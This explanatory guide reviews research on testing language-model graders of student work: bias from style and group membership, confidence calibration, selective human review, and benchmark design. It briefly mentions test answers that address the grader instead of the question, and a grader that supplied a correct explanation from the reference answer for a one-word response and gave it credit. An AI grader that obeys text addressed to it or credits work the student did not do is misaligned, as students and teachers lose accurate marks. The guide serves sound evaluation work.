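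An examiner should also mark both versions, some weeks apart or mixed in with other scripts. If the examiner's mark changes, either the rewrite altered the content or the examiner also responds to style. *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (Walsh and Ivan, 2026) reports that earlier researchers found large differences between human marks for the same text with and without spelling errors.

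The test set also needs some non-answers, such as "I don't know", and answers with text that addresses the grader instead of the question. Neither should earn marks. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, the model rejected more than 90% of both kinds. In some failures, the student's whole answer was the word "solution", and the model filled in a correct explanation from the reference answer and gave credit for it.

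### Results of paired tests

The largest effects come from *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (Jadhav, Danve and Shaw, 2026). The researchers wrote good answers to 20 mathematics questions, 20 programming tasks and 20 essay questions, then rewrote each answer with grammar errors, in casual language and with second-language phrasing. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, two open-weight models, scored every version from 1 to 10. The prompt told them to ignore grammar, spelling, style and informal language.

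| Change to the essay | Points lost, Llama | Points lost, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Casual language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Second-language phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The losses varied little from essay to essay. Because the scores are whole numbers, the reported averages and effect sizes imply that Llama took exactly two points off at least 16 of the 20 casual essays, and that Qwen took exactly one point off 18 of the 20 with second-language phrasing. In mathematics and programming, the average loss was never more than 0.4 points. However, both models gave nearly full marks to most of the mathematics answers, so this shows only that style hardly affects the marks for plainly correct answers, and doesn't show what happens when a casual answer is half right.

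These essays were artificial, and the researchers gave each question a single human score, so nobody knows how an examiner would have marked the rewrites. A casual version of an argument can also lose some precision, which might justify part of the penalty, but probably not two points on almost every essay.

Walsh and Ivan got much more reassuring results with 545 real responses, in which students described what they would do in a difficult situation at work or university. The scores, from 1 to 5, were for skills such as collaboration.

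| Change to the response | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 3.11 |
| Added a summary of the situation, making it 77% longer | 3.12 |
| Repeated the whole response | 2.82 |
| Added a stock phrase about being respectful | 3.28 |
| Random errors in 30% of the characters | 2.98 |
| Simplest rewrite | 2.89 |
| Most complex rewrite | 3.22 |
| Swapped for an answer to another question on the same skill | 2.38 |
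| Swapped for an answer to a question on a different skill | 1.69 |

Padding did not raise scores, whereas an older kind of scoring system had given 0.93 more points on a six-point scale when researchers repeated the text. The simplest rewrite lowered scores by 0.22 points, about 5% of the range from lowest to highest score. Llama marked casual essays down by 21% of that range.

The results for swapped answers are less reassuring. Answers to the wrong question still averaged 2.38 when they concerned the same skill, and only 13% of these answers got the lowest score. In a course that marks content, nearly all of them should get zero.

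Several differences between the trials could explain the contrast. Walsh and Ivan used newer models from the GPT-5 series, and in their system the model only checks for specified behaviours. A formula fitted to human scores then calculates the result, so a general impression of quality has less influence. Both researchers work for the company that runs the test. They also report only averages, and an average shift of 0.01 could mean that scores hardly changed or that increases and decreases nearly cancelled out.

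*Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* reports a result between the two. On short school science answers, paraphrasing hardly affected Qwen 2.5 72B's agreement with the human labels. Typing errors, scanning errors and filler words lowered agreement measurably, and synonyms lowered it most, though the faulty swaps explain part of that drop. Walsh and Ivan's newer system coped with far heavier spelling errors, so a course can't assume either result for its own grader. It can test that grader on fifty answers in seven versions each, a total of 350 texts, which a model can mark in minutes.

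### Writing style and length in real marks

Corsi and colleagues also looked for the influence of style in marks for unaltered work. They measured 33 features of the writing in the 608 test assignments, such as length, vocabulary range, sentence structure and spelling errors, and condensed them into six scales. Together with the university each assignment came from, these scales accounted for 38.5% of the variance in the models' combined marks but only 11.1% of the variance in the examiners' marks. For individual models' marks, the figure ranged from 32% to 36.5%.

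It is tempting to conclude that the models reward style more than three times as heavily as examiners do. But the number of marks that go with each feature is much more alike:

| Difference between assignments | Marks from examiners | Marks from models |
|---|---|---|
| One unit more length and information | +0.98 | +0.84 |
| One unit richer vocabulary | +0.58 | +0.73 |
| One unit more complex sentences | +0.01 | +0.34 |
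| Manchester Met instead of Cambridge | −7.70 | −6.94 |

The percentages differ so much mainly because the models' marks are closer together than the examiners', so a gap of about seven marks between universities makes up a much larger share of their variance. Writing isn't the only source of that gap, because the prompts named the university and included its usual distribution of marks. The models gave about as many marks as examiners did for length and vocabulary, but far fewer for everything the 33 features don't capture.

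The variance that the features don't explain comes partly from the quality of the argument and partly from examiners' error. If the examiners' marks have a reliability of 0.60, the features and the university account for 0.111 / 0.60 = 18.5% of the variance in the true marks. The reliability would have to be as low as 0.29 for this figure to reach 38.5%, so examiners' error probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

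Sentence complexity is the only feature that seems to correlate with the models' marks but not the examiners'. However, the examiners' correlation is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about −0.32 to +0.34 that just includes the models' correlation. A correlation also can't show that the models give unfair credit for long sentences, because students who write complex sentences may also make more careful arguments, and the models may be rewarding the arguments. A paired test would settle this by splitting the long sentences in half, keeping the argument the same, and marking the assignments again.

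Lin found that longer answers to the same question got higher marks from all six graders, with typical rank correlations of 0.60 to 0.74. This correlation can mislead, because Claude Sonnet 5's answers were 2.3 times as long as GPT-5.6 Luna's but averaged almost the same mark, 86.8% against 87.5%. At the highest reasoning setting, Luna's answers averaged 234 characters and beat Sonnet's 538-character answers by 5.5% of full marks. Lin's explanation is that an answer that covers more of the required points is usually both longer and better, so length accompanies quality but doesn't itself earn marks.

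Even this comparison isn't conclusive, because the averages would look the same if Sonnet's answers had been slightly worse in content and had gained a few marks for length. The graders also had an official answer for most questions, which gave them a better basis for marking than length. Padding an answer isolates the effect of length because the content stays fixed, and in Walsh and Ivan's trial it made no difference to the marks.

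### Differences between groups of students

If a model marks down second-language phrasing, it will mark down some groups of students more than others. Detecting this requires comparing the model's errors across groups rather than the groups' average marks, because the groups may differ in how much they know.

*Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026), a study of French language exams, uses three such measures. The first shows whether the errors are larger for one group, and the second shows whether they favour one group more often. The third repeats the second comparison among candidates who received the same mark from examiners. On the main set of essays, the researchers found no bias by gender, task or the language candidates use. On essays where human raters agreed less, a candidate's language accounted for up to 20% of the variation in the size of one model's errors.

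The third measure can show a gap even when the grader is fair. In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) trained the open-weight model Gemma 3 on 480 marked essays and had it score 12,100 others from the TOEFL, an English test for university applicants. The writers had eleven first languages, and the public data give official scores only as low, medium or high bands. Within each band, the model scored speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish 0.21 to 0.33 points higher on a five-point scale than speakers of Japanese, Korean and Chinese. It placed 52% of the European group's low-band essays in a higher band, compared with 34% of the East Asian group's.

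Gayed gives two possible explanations. The model may respond to features of writing that come from the writer's first language and are unrelated to quality, or the European writers may have been better within each band, since a band covers several scores. The official results favour the second explanation. German speakers had 61% of their essays in the high band and Japanese speakers 17%, so a German speaker's medium essay was probably nearer the top of the medium band than a Japanese speaker's. Across the eleven languages, the model's apparent generosity and the share of essays in the high band have a rank correlation of about 0.96. Hindi speakers, who are in neither group, had the second-highest share of high essays and the third-most generous scores. Even a flawless grader would therefore have shown a gap, though this doesn't rule out bias.

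Examiners' errors can also make an accurate model look biased when a course compares students with equal marks. In a group with a high average, a low mark is more likely to be an examiner's mistake, so an accurate model will appear to favour that group. The comparison can also miss real bias. If examiners mark second-language writers down and the model does the same, the model's errors, measured against the examiners' marks, will show no bias. Paired rewrites avoid both problems because they don't depend on the examiner's mark.

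Direct information about a student may also affect a model's marks. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025), a review, describes a study in which ChatGPT 3.5 gave lower scores when the prompt mentioned a low-income background or an under-performing school. In *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, Hardy (2026) gave ChatGPT the same primary-school essay twice, changing one word in the description of the student. The essay got one mark out of two when the student was described as "White" and zero when the student was described as "Black". A single pair of marks is weak evidence of bias, since Lin's graders occasionally gave the same answer zero and full marks when nothing had changed. To show bias, a teacher would have to run both versions many times, on many essays. Teachers can avoid most of the risk by removing names and personal details before marking.

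Differences in marking between groups are hard to detect in one course. Suppose the model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.59 marks, as in the 100-answer example, and it marks one group 0.2 marks too low on average. The teacher would need about 140 independent answers from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the teacher instead rewrites answers with second-language phrasing, and the resulting shifts in marks have a standard deviation of 0.4, just over 30 pairs of original and rewritten answers are enough.

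## Testing whether the model knows when its mark is wrong

Selective grading means accepting the marks the model is confident in and having an examiner mark the rest. It can save work even when the model is too inaccurate to mark alone, but only if the model's wrong marks usually come with low confidence. To check this, the teacher needs the model's confidence score and the examiner's mark for every answer in the test set.

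### Overconfident and lenient marking

A grader is overconfident if its marks are right less often than its confidence implies. Raikote, Randl and colleagues (2026), in *CHiL(L)Grader*, write the condition as

P(mark is right | confidence = c) < c

If a grader gives 100 marks, each with a confidence of 0.90, and only 75 match the examiner's, it is overconfident. Exact matches are rare on a long scale, so there a mark has to count as right if it falls within a tolerance that the course fixes beforehand.

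Overconfidence is a separate fault from leniency, and a harsh grader can be overconfident too. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) compares seven models with teaching assistants on student projects marked out of 100. All seven models marked lower on average than the teaching assistants, by amounts ranging from 6.3 points for Haiku 4.5 to 48.1 for GPT-6 Sol. Part of the gap may be because the models had no execution report and used slightly different criteria. If GPT-6 Sol had reported 0.95 confidence in those marks, it would have been both very harsh and very overconfident. Adding points to every mark would correct much of the harshness, but the confidence scores would still not show which marks to check.

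### Where a confidence score comes from

The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is in its mark. In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026) had models decide whether an answer met a criterion and state their confidence from 1 to 10. They converted each confidence c to (c − 1) / 9, so a 9 becomes 0.89.

A second method uses the model's probabilities. A language model writes in short units called tokens and calculates a probability for each possible next token. If the verdict is "yes", the confidence is the total probability of "yes" and its spelling variants at that point. This method needs only one run, but not every provider reveals the probabilities.

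The teacher can also have the model mark the answer several times, with some randomness switched on, and take the most common verdict. The confidence is the share of runs that gave that verdict, so four out of five is a confidence of 0.8. Marking an answer five times costs five times as much as marking it once.

These three methods all rely on the model. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs*, add a fourth that uses examiners' marks on similar answers. Software converts marked answers into embeddings and sorts them into groups with similar meanings. If p is the share of correct answers in a group, the group's disagreement is

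H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

H is 0 if the examiners gave every answer in the group the same label, 0.47 if nine out of ten were correct, and 1 if half were. A new answer gets the H of the nearest group. The correct definition of a p-value and the fluent but wrong one use nearly the same words, so they could easily end up in one group. Both would then get a high H and go to an examiner, even if the model gave the wrong one full marks on every run.

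### Four measures on 1,000 marks

Suppose a model marks 1,000 answers with three levels of confidence.

| Confidence | Marks | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 510 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 0.85 | 300 | 210 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| 0.60 | 100 | 55 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of marks in each group:

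ECE = 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.11

With real data, the software usually sorts the marks into ten confidence bands before calculating the expected calibration error (ECE). ECE ignores whether confidence is above or below accuracy, so an underconfident grader can have the same ECE as an overconfident one.

A low ECE doesn't mean the confidence is useful. The model is right on 775 of the 1,000 marks. If it attached a confidence of 0.775 to every mark, ECE would be zero, but the teacher couldn't tell from the confidence which marks to check.

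The Brier score is the mean of (c − y)², where c is the confidence and y is 1 if the mark is right and 0 if it is wrong. A lower score is better. In the example, the model's confidence gives a score of 0.177 and a constant confidence of 0.775 gives 0.174, so the model's confidence is slightly worse than the constant by this measure.

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) measures only the ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right mark has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The example has an AUC of 0.64, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

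Coverage at a fixed error rate is the most practical of the four measures. It is the largest share of marks that the course can accept, starting with the most confident, while keeping the error rate among them within a limit. With a limit of 10%, the course in the example can't accept any marks, because even the most confident group is wrong 15% of the time. It can accept 60% of marks with a limit of 15%, and 90% with a limit of 20%.

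Accepting only the top group therefore automates 60% of the marking and leaves 90 wrong marks uncorrected. If the teacher had instead sent the examiner 400 answers chosen at random, about 135 wrong marks would have remained among the other 600, about 45 more than with the confidence scores.

Recalibration replaces each confidence with the accuracy measured at that level, so 0.95 becomes 0.85 here. This reduces ECE to zero but doesn't change the ranking, so the same 90 wrong marks are still accepted. It does help the teacher choose a threshold, because the scores now show how many errors to expect.

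### Confidence from the model alone

Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues compared the first three methods on seven open-weight models and three datasets: long chemistry answers (RiceChem), school science answers (SciEntsBank) and short answers about electrical circuits (Beetle). The models' verdicts matched the human labels about 70–78% of the time.

Stated confidence had the lowest ECE, averaging 0.166, compared with 0.229 for repetition and 0.235 for token probabilities. But 86% of the stated and token-based confidence scores, taken together, were above 0.8.

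Repetition did badly because the models rarely changed their verdict. All five runs agreed in 89.5% of cases. Since at least a fifth of the verdicts were wrong and only about a tenth were not unanimous, more than half of the wrong verdicts must have been unanimous. As with repeated marks for essays, verdicts that stayed the same were often wrong.

The next table shows coverage with a 10% error limit, averaged over the four larger models.

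| Dataset | Stated confidence | Token probability | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 3.8% | 0% | 0% |
| SciEntsBank | 31.0% | 19.8% | 0.4% |
| Beetle | 16.6% | 1.2% | 0.1% |

For the three smaller models, coverage never exceeded 9.4%. The researchers recommend using stated confidence to decide which marks to accept, but acknowledge that it covers only a modest share of them under strict limits. An examiner would still have to mark about 96% of the chemistry answers.

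The method with the best ECE wasn't always the best at ranking. Among the larger models, token probabilities had a higher AUC than stated confidence on two of the three datasets. GPT-OSS-120B had the best calibration of the seven models, with an average ECE of 0.100, but its average AUC was only 0.668, close to the example's 0.64. Its stated confidences were mostly between 0.7 and 0.9, near its accuracy of about 76%, which is enough to keep ECE low. Having it reason for longer hardly changed its calibration.

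Coverage depends on accuracy as well as confidence. A grader that is right 92% of the time could meet a 10% error limit without confidence scores, so a stronger current model might grade far more answers automatically than these models did.

### Adding marks from the course

Cong and colleagues got much higher coverage by using some marks from examiners. They had GPT-OSS-20B, one of the smaller models in the other trial, label 4,562 SciEntsBank answers as correct or incorrect. They used 10% of the answers to set up the confidence measure and the rest to test it. A small statistical model, trained on the human labels, combined stated confidence, token probability, repetition, disagreement among similar answers, and answer length.

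Accuracy on all answers was 0.704. When the researchers set aside the least confident 40%, accuracy on the rest rose to about 0.900. At that setting, the examiner would mark about 1,640 answers, and about 250 of the 2,460 accepted labels would be wrong. Without the similar answers, the combined measure's Brier score worsened from 0.138 to 0.172.

After recalibration on the set-up answers, repetition had a lower ECE than stated confidence (0.029 against 0.051), the reverse of what Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues found. The two results are compatible because their scores were raw, and recalibration removes much of the overconfidence from any method. Token probability was also the worst method at ranking answers here, though it had ranked them well in the other trial. Course staff therefore have to compare the methods on their own grader.

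Raikote and colleagues go further and train the grader itself, a small open-weight model called Qwen-2.5-7B, on past marking. They then recalibrate it with temperature scaling, which divides the model's log-probability score for each possible mark by a number T before converting the scores back into probabilities. This changes the model's confidence but never its chosen mark. For example, if a model gives one mark a probability of 0.95 and the only alternative 0.05, the odds are 19 to 1. With T = 2, the odds become √19 to 1, or about 4.4 to 1, and the confidence falls to 0.81.

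The system accepts marks above a confidence threshold and sends the others to an examiner, then trains further on the examiner's corrections. In the trial, the researchers used existing marks in place of an examiner. They report that the system marked 35–65% of answers automatically at a QWK of at least 0.80, but their detailed results are less consistent.

| Answers | Share accepted | QWK, accepted | QWK, sent to examiner |
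|---|---|---|---|
| Data mining, master's course | 35.1% | 0.882 | 0.535 |
| Engineering, threshold 0.5 | 90.3% | 0.672 | 0.085 |
| Engineering, threshold 0.8 | 44.6% | 0.840 | 0.420 |
| School science, best round after corrections | 36.1% | 0.764 | 0.253 |
| School science, following round | 43.2% | 0.410 | 0.327 |

QWK reached 0.80 after corrections in only two of these rows, and never for school science. The data mining figure comes from 46 accepted answers, about five of which were off by more than one mark. QWK also rises with the spread of marks, so it can be higher for the accepted answers even if the typical error is the same. In the data mining course, however, the average error was 0.7 marks on accepted answers and 2.2 on the others, on scales of 5 to 10 marks. A course that uses selective grading should report this difference in error alongside QWK.

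Other methods offer a formal guarantee but need some locally marked answers. *Beyond the Score* (2025) applies conformal prediction to essay scoring. The grader returns a set of possible marks instead of a single mark, and a calibration sample of marked essays determines how large the sets must be to contain the examiner's mark at least 90% of the time. A course could accept an answer when its set contains only one mark, and send it to an examiner when the set contains more, such as {2, 3}. However, the 90% is an average over all answers, so the single marks that the course accepts could be wrong more than 10% of the time.

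Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, guarantee the accuracy of the accepted verdicts themselves. Their system tries a cheap model first and passes the case to a stronger one if the confidence is too low. GPT-4 almost never reached 80% agreement with people on a set of comparisons between chatbot replies. On the same set, the system guaranteed more than 80% agreement while judging almost 80% of cases. Both guarantees assume that new cases resemble the calibration cases.

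### Comparing a mark with the student's other marks

A mark can also look doubtful when it doesn't fit the student's results on the rest of the exam. Item response theory, a statistical model from educational testing, estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty, then predicts how well the student should do on each question. If the language model gives a strong student zero on an easy question, an examiner looks at the answer.

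*Assessing Confidence in AI-Assisted Grading of Physics Exams through Psychometrics* (Kortemeyer and Nöhl, 2024) used this together with other thresholds on a physics exam. R² with the human marks was about 0.91 when the AI handled half of the marking and 0.96 when it handled a fifth. In *Artificial-Intelligence Grading Assistance for Handwritten Components of a Calculus Exam* (2025), R² rose from 0.85 without selection to 0.89 when 81% of the AI's marks were accepted. The same kind of filter helped less on a chemistry exam, where *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a better linear fit with the human marks but only marginal improvement in the other measures of quality.

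This method is least likely to catch errors that fit a student's record, which is a problem for fairness. If a student who has done badly elsewhere writes one excellent answer and the model wrongly gives it zero, the zero matches the prediction and the course accepts it.

### Why a threshold may fail on new questions

A threshold or temperature reflects how one model's confidence related to its accuracy on one set of answers, and that relation can change with the course. Raikote and colleagues found that the best temperature for the engineering answers was 1.816, which lowers confidence. The best temperature for the data mining answers was 0.337, which raises confidence, so the grader had been underconfident on that course. Using the engineering value for data mining would have made the calibration worse.

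Accuracy can also fall sharply on new questions. Before any corrections, the data mining grader had a QWK of 0.705 on questions it had trained on and 0.365 on unfamiliar ones. One round of corrections raised the second figure to 0.474, based on only 42 answers. Cong and colleagues' test doesn't cover this case, because they drew the set-up answers at random from the same collection as the test answers, so most questions were probably in both. This matters because a group of similar marked answers is much less informative about a question whose answers nobody has marked yet.

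*Towards Reliable LLM Grading Through Self-Consistency and Selective Human Review* (Korthals, Akrong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a threshold carries over to later assignments in the same course. The data came from 46 students on a programming course for psychologists at the University of Amsterdam. Three small models marked every answer 20 times, and up to four of the researchers marked it independently. On the first assignment, the best threshold was typically 70% agreement between runs.

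On the next four assignments, that threshold was too low for each model used alone. Many wrong marks had more than 70% agreement, so nobody would have checked them. With GPT-5-nano, even after the researchers replaced all the flagged marks with human ones, one student's grade on the fourth assignment was still 1.9 points outside the range of the human grades, on a ten-point scale.

For each new exam, an examiner should therefore mark some answers to every question before the course sets the threshold. The course can then choose the threshold using half of those answers and measure the errors on the other half, to avoid picking one that worked only by chance.

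### Agreement between models

Adding other models may not reveal the errors that repeating one model misses, because models often make the same mistakes, as Corsi and colleagues found with essays. Agreement between models is therefore much weaker evidence that a mark is correct than agreement between independent markers.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much weaker. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority of 100 people. If k models' errors have an average correlation of φ, their votes carry about as much information as

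k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. Here φ was 0.391, so nine models were worth 9 / 4.13 = 2.2 votes. Where all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. The majority verdict was right on 72.0% of items, hardly better than the best single model's 71.8%.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tended to have more strongly correlated errors, so choosing better models may not make their errors more independent.

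A single model's agreement with itself can be even weaker evidence. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 50 repeated answers to each of a set of graduate-level science questions. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini agreed with itself less often but was about as accurate. The percentages won't carry over to a course, because these models are old and both this study and Kohli's used tasks other than marking. But the correlated errors on essays suggest that the same problem will occur in marking.

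Disagreement between models is more useful, because at least one of them must be wrong. Korthals and colleagues had GPT-5, Codestral and Llama 3.3 70B mark each answer in the last four assignments seven times. They replaced the majority mark with a human mark when fewer than 70% of the runs agreed.

| Grader | Course grades within the human range | Human marking time saved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, majority of runs | 78% | all |
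| GPT-5, flagged answers re-marked | 87% | about 93% |
| Three models, majority of runs | 24% | all |
| Three models, flagged answers re-marked | 96% | about 40% |

The majority mark from the three models was far less accurate than GPT-5's alone, because the other two models made it worse. But the models' disagreements exposed errors that GPT-5 repeated on nearly every run. The test's design partly explains the 96%, since the replacement marks came from the same people whose grades defined the range, and the three models sent them much more work. A fair comparison would have had people re-mark the same number of GPT-5-marked answers, chosen at random.

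Some errors will escape both kinds of check because they come from the criteria. On the same course, GPT-4o had often penalised students who wrote "you cannot divide by 0", because the criteria required them to mention division by zero explicitly. It marked 45% of the answers to that question wrongly. After the researchers reworded the rule, the newer models marked 14% wrongly. The change of models may explain part of the improvement, but a badly worded rule can lead any model that follows it to mark wrongly on every run.

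An examiner therefore also has to mark a random sample of the accepted answers without seeing the model's marks. If 59 answers, each from a different student, all get the same mark from the examiner and the model, the examiner can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the accepted marks differ from the mark the examiner would give. If one mark in the sample differs, the sample has to contain 93 answers to support the same claim.

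## Building a valid benchmark for a course

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions, answers and marks, with rules for testing graders on it, so that people can compare graders or retest one later. It is valid for a course if a grader's result on it predicts how accurately that grader will mark the course's future answers. Researchers have published many sets of marked answers. These sets differ from a university course in ways that affect the result, though using one would save a teacher a lot of work.

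### What the published datasets contain

For years, most research on grading short answers relied on a few datasets. SciEntsBank and Beetle give each answer a label such as "correct" or "contradictory" instead of a mark. Mohler has answers from a data structures course at the University of North Texas, marked from 0 to 5. ASAP, from a 2012 public competition, has a set of essays and a separate set of short answers.

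Sonkar, Ni and colleagues (2024) report in *Automated Long Answer Grading with RiceChem Dataset* that answers in the first three datasets average 10 to 18 words. The answers in their own dataset, RiceChem, come from a university chemistry course and average 120 words.

Three datasets appeared in 2026. *ALICE* (Sun, Gombert and colleagues, 2026) introduced a large set of German school answers in October. *Beyond Score Accuracy* (Zhao, Jiao and Xu, 2026) analyses JorGPT, a dataset from computing courses at the Universidad Francisco de Vitoria in Spain. *ExamQ-Gen* (Anghel, Pecheanu and colleagues, 2026) uses answers written by two language models instead of students.

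| Dataset | Level and subject | Answers | Questions | Marking material | Who marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciEntsBank | school science | 10,804 | 197 | reference answer | two people, with a third to decide |
| Beetle | upper secondary, electricity | 3,941 | 56 | reference answer | human annotators |
| RiceChem | university chemistry | 1,264 | 4 | 27 yes-or-no criteria | several teaching assistants |
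| ALICE | school science and mathematics | 16,572 | 112 | sample solution and described levels | subject experts |
| JorGPT | university computing | 3,041 | 50 | ideal answer | one instructor |
| ExamQ-Gen | first-year university computing | 300, by models | 150 | reference answer | one instructor |

Sun and colleagues list the material that comes with 13 short-answer datasets, and they don't list a syllabus for any of them. ALICE comes closest, because experts also scored most of its answers for particular concepts and skills that resemble learning outcomes, such as activation energy and formulating a hypothesis.

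Many datasets also lack marking criteria. *Rubric Spans are Label Representations* uses six datasets, but only two came with criteria, so the researchers used a language model to write criteria for the other four. A test that uses the generated criteria partly measures how closely they match the examiners' rules.

Researchers can also lose criteria when they prepare the data. The original RiceChem files have columns for errors, including one that flags an incorrect statement in an otherwise acceptable answer. *Autorubric* (2026) describes keeping only the 27 criteria for correct content and dropping the error columns and 24 blank answers. In that form, the benchmark can't show whether a grader detects a false statement next to a true one.

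### Results on new questions and datasets

Sun and colleagues set aside 22 of ALICE's 112 questions, along with some of the answers to the other 90. They trained small models on the remaining answers and measured their macro-F1. The F1 score for one level is high only if the grader identifies most of the answers at that level and seldom assigns other answers to it. Macro-F1 is the average of these scores over all levels, so a rare level counts as much as a common one.

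| What the model scores | Best trained model, familiar questions | Best trained model, new questions | GPT-5-mini without training, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | 76.7 | 69.5 | 66.1 |
| Concepts | 72.5 | 60.0 | 59.9 |
| Skills | 71.8 | 65.4 | 59.5 |

The trained models lost 6 to 13 points on questions they had not seen. GPT-5-mini, which only received a prompt, did nearly as well on concepts as the best trained model. But its score for whole answers depended heavily on the criteria, rising from 43.3 with only the names of the levels to 64.0 when descriptions of the levels were added.

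The figure of 59.5 for skills is weaker than it looks, because GPT-5-mini's QWK on the same task was only 0.33, compared with 0.65 to 0.78 between the experts, depending on the subject.

RiceChem shows a larger drop. A small model correctly decided whether an answer met a criterion in 86.8% of cases when it was trained on other answers to the same questions. When Sonkar and colleagues trained it on answers to three questions and tested it on the fourth, accuracy fell to between 60.6% and 68.7%.

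Seuti and Ray Choudhury combined 14 English datasets into S-GRADES, published in March 2026, and tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Scout on it. The models' average QWK was 0.42 to 0.43 on essays and 0.34 to 0.43 on short answers. Stronger models have since replaced all three, so these averages are a poor guide to the agreement a course would get today.

In a more useful test, they gave the models five marked examples from one dataset and had them mark answers from another. When the models marked essays using examples from a different set of essays, Gemini's QWK rose by 9%, GPT-4o mini's fell by 5% and Llama's fell by 96%. When short science answers served as examples for short English writing tasks, QWK fell by 9% to 17%. Llama's QWK may have fallen so far partly because the example essays had marks of up to 6, while some of the target essays had marks of up to 60.

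Combining questions marked on different scales can also inflate QWK. The models reached a QWK of about 0.95 on the ASAP essays, whose eight sets have maximum marks from 3 to 60. If the platform calculates one QWK across all eight sets, a grader could score well just by using the right scale for each set. A course should therefore calculate QWK separately for each question.

### Questions, answers and marks

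A course benchmark should contain the syllabus and the criteria the examiners used, including their rules for errors. Without the syllabus, nobody can run the wrong-syllabus control, so a good result would show only that the grader agrees with the examiners. Removing the criteria or rewriting them later would give the grader a different task from the one the examiners had.

The answers should come from real students. In ExamQ-Gen, the instructor gave 284 of the 300 model-written answers the lowest or highest mark (1 or 10). Such a set hardly tests partial credit, where graders make many of their errors.

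How the questions were produced also mattered. The grading model's marks were off by an average of 0.81 points on 80 questions from past exams, but by 3.81 on 70 questions that a model had generated from the course script. Judging by the instructor's average marks, a grader that gave each answer to the generated questions a 1 would have been off by 4.22, only slightly more than the model. The grading model also failed 50 of the 54 answers written by the model Mistral that the instructor had given full marks. Anghel and colleagues used the generated questions and reference answers without correcting them, so faulty reference answers may have caused some of these errors.

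Model-written answers are still useful for rare cases, such as a misconception that only one student in 200 has. The teacher should keep them in a separate part of the benchmark, with the paired wording tests, and leave them out of the main accuracy figure.

The real answers have to cover the whole range of marks. *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring* (2026) reports that agreement falls for answers of middling quality, and a random sample from an easy question would contain few of them. The teacher can include extra weak and middling answers, but then has to correct for this when calculating the overall error rate. Suppose a grader is wrong on 5% of the answers that deserve full marks and on 30% of the others. In a class where 80% of answers deserve full marks, its error rate is 10%. In a benchmark where only half do, it is 17.5%. The teacher can recover the 10%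 figure by weighting each group's error rate by that group's share of the class.

At least two examiners should mark every answer independently, and the benchmark should keep each examiner's marks. The Linux exam dataset from Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues is a good model because it includes all three examiners' separate marks and comments.

Marks for each criterion are also worth keeping. In JorGPT, three language models scored every answer on coverage, reasoning and terminology as well as overall. Zhao and colleagues found correlations of 0.82 to 0.99 between these separate scores, and concluded that they largely repeat a single judgement. That is probably right, but the scores may also correlate because students who cover more of the content reason better. The JorGPT data can't distinguish these explanations, because the instructor gave each answer only one overall mark.

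The instructor's comments revealed misconceptions that the marks couldn't. For answers given 0 to 2 marks out of ten, 31.5% of the instructor's comments pointed out a misconception, compared with 5% to 7% of the models' comments. The figures are rough because the researchers detected misconceptions by searching for words such as "incorrect". But a gap this wide suggests that the models often gave a low mark for missing content without noticing what the student had misunderstood. This matters most if a course plans to show students the grader's explanations.

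### Holding out questions and courses

The teacher should test the grader on different questions from those used to write the prompt, choose the model and set any correction. A prompted grader doesn't train on answers, but the teacher adjusts its instructions after seeing its mistakes, and the adjustments may only help with those questions. The teacher should write separate criteria for the test questions, as for a real exam, and not revise them after seeing the model's marks.

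JorGPT shows why a correction for average error may fail on new material. DeepSeek V3.2 marked 0.55 points too low on average, but 1.16 points too low on questions about software architecture and 0.32 points too high on questions about Spring Boot, a framework for building web applications. Adding 0.55 to every mark would remove the overall average error but raise the average error on Spring Boot questions to 0.87 points too high.

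If a university wants to use the grader in courses it hasn't tested, it should hold out whole courses in the same way. It should also test on a later year's students, because teaching and students change. *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring* developed its graders on answers from 669 school students and tested them on answers that 152 others wrote two years later.

### Keeping the test out of the training data

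Leakage happens when test material ends up in a model's training data. It does the most damage when students' answers leak together with their marks, because the model may then reproduce some of those marks from memory, and the test no longer measures how well the model marks answers.

Most well-known datasets have been online for years, so models may have been trained on them. S-GRADES keeps the marks for its test answers on a private server. Researchers download the answers, grade them with their systems and upload the results, which the server compares with the marks. This stops people from looking up the marks on the platform, but 11 of the 14 datasets are public elsewhere, so the same marks could still be in a model's training data.

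A recent exam is safer because the model is less likely to have trained on it. UCLouvain sets a new entrance exam every year, so it could repeat Schaus and Ronval's test with new answers. A course can do the same by adding each year's exam to its benchmark and using last year's test questions for set-up. It should also check that the model's provider doesn't train on the text it receives, because otherwise the first test could leak the benchmark into training data.

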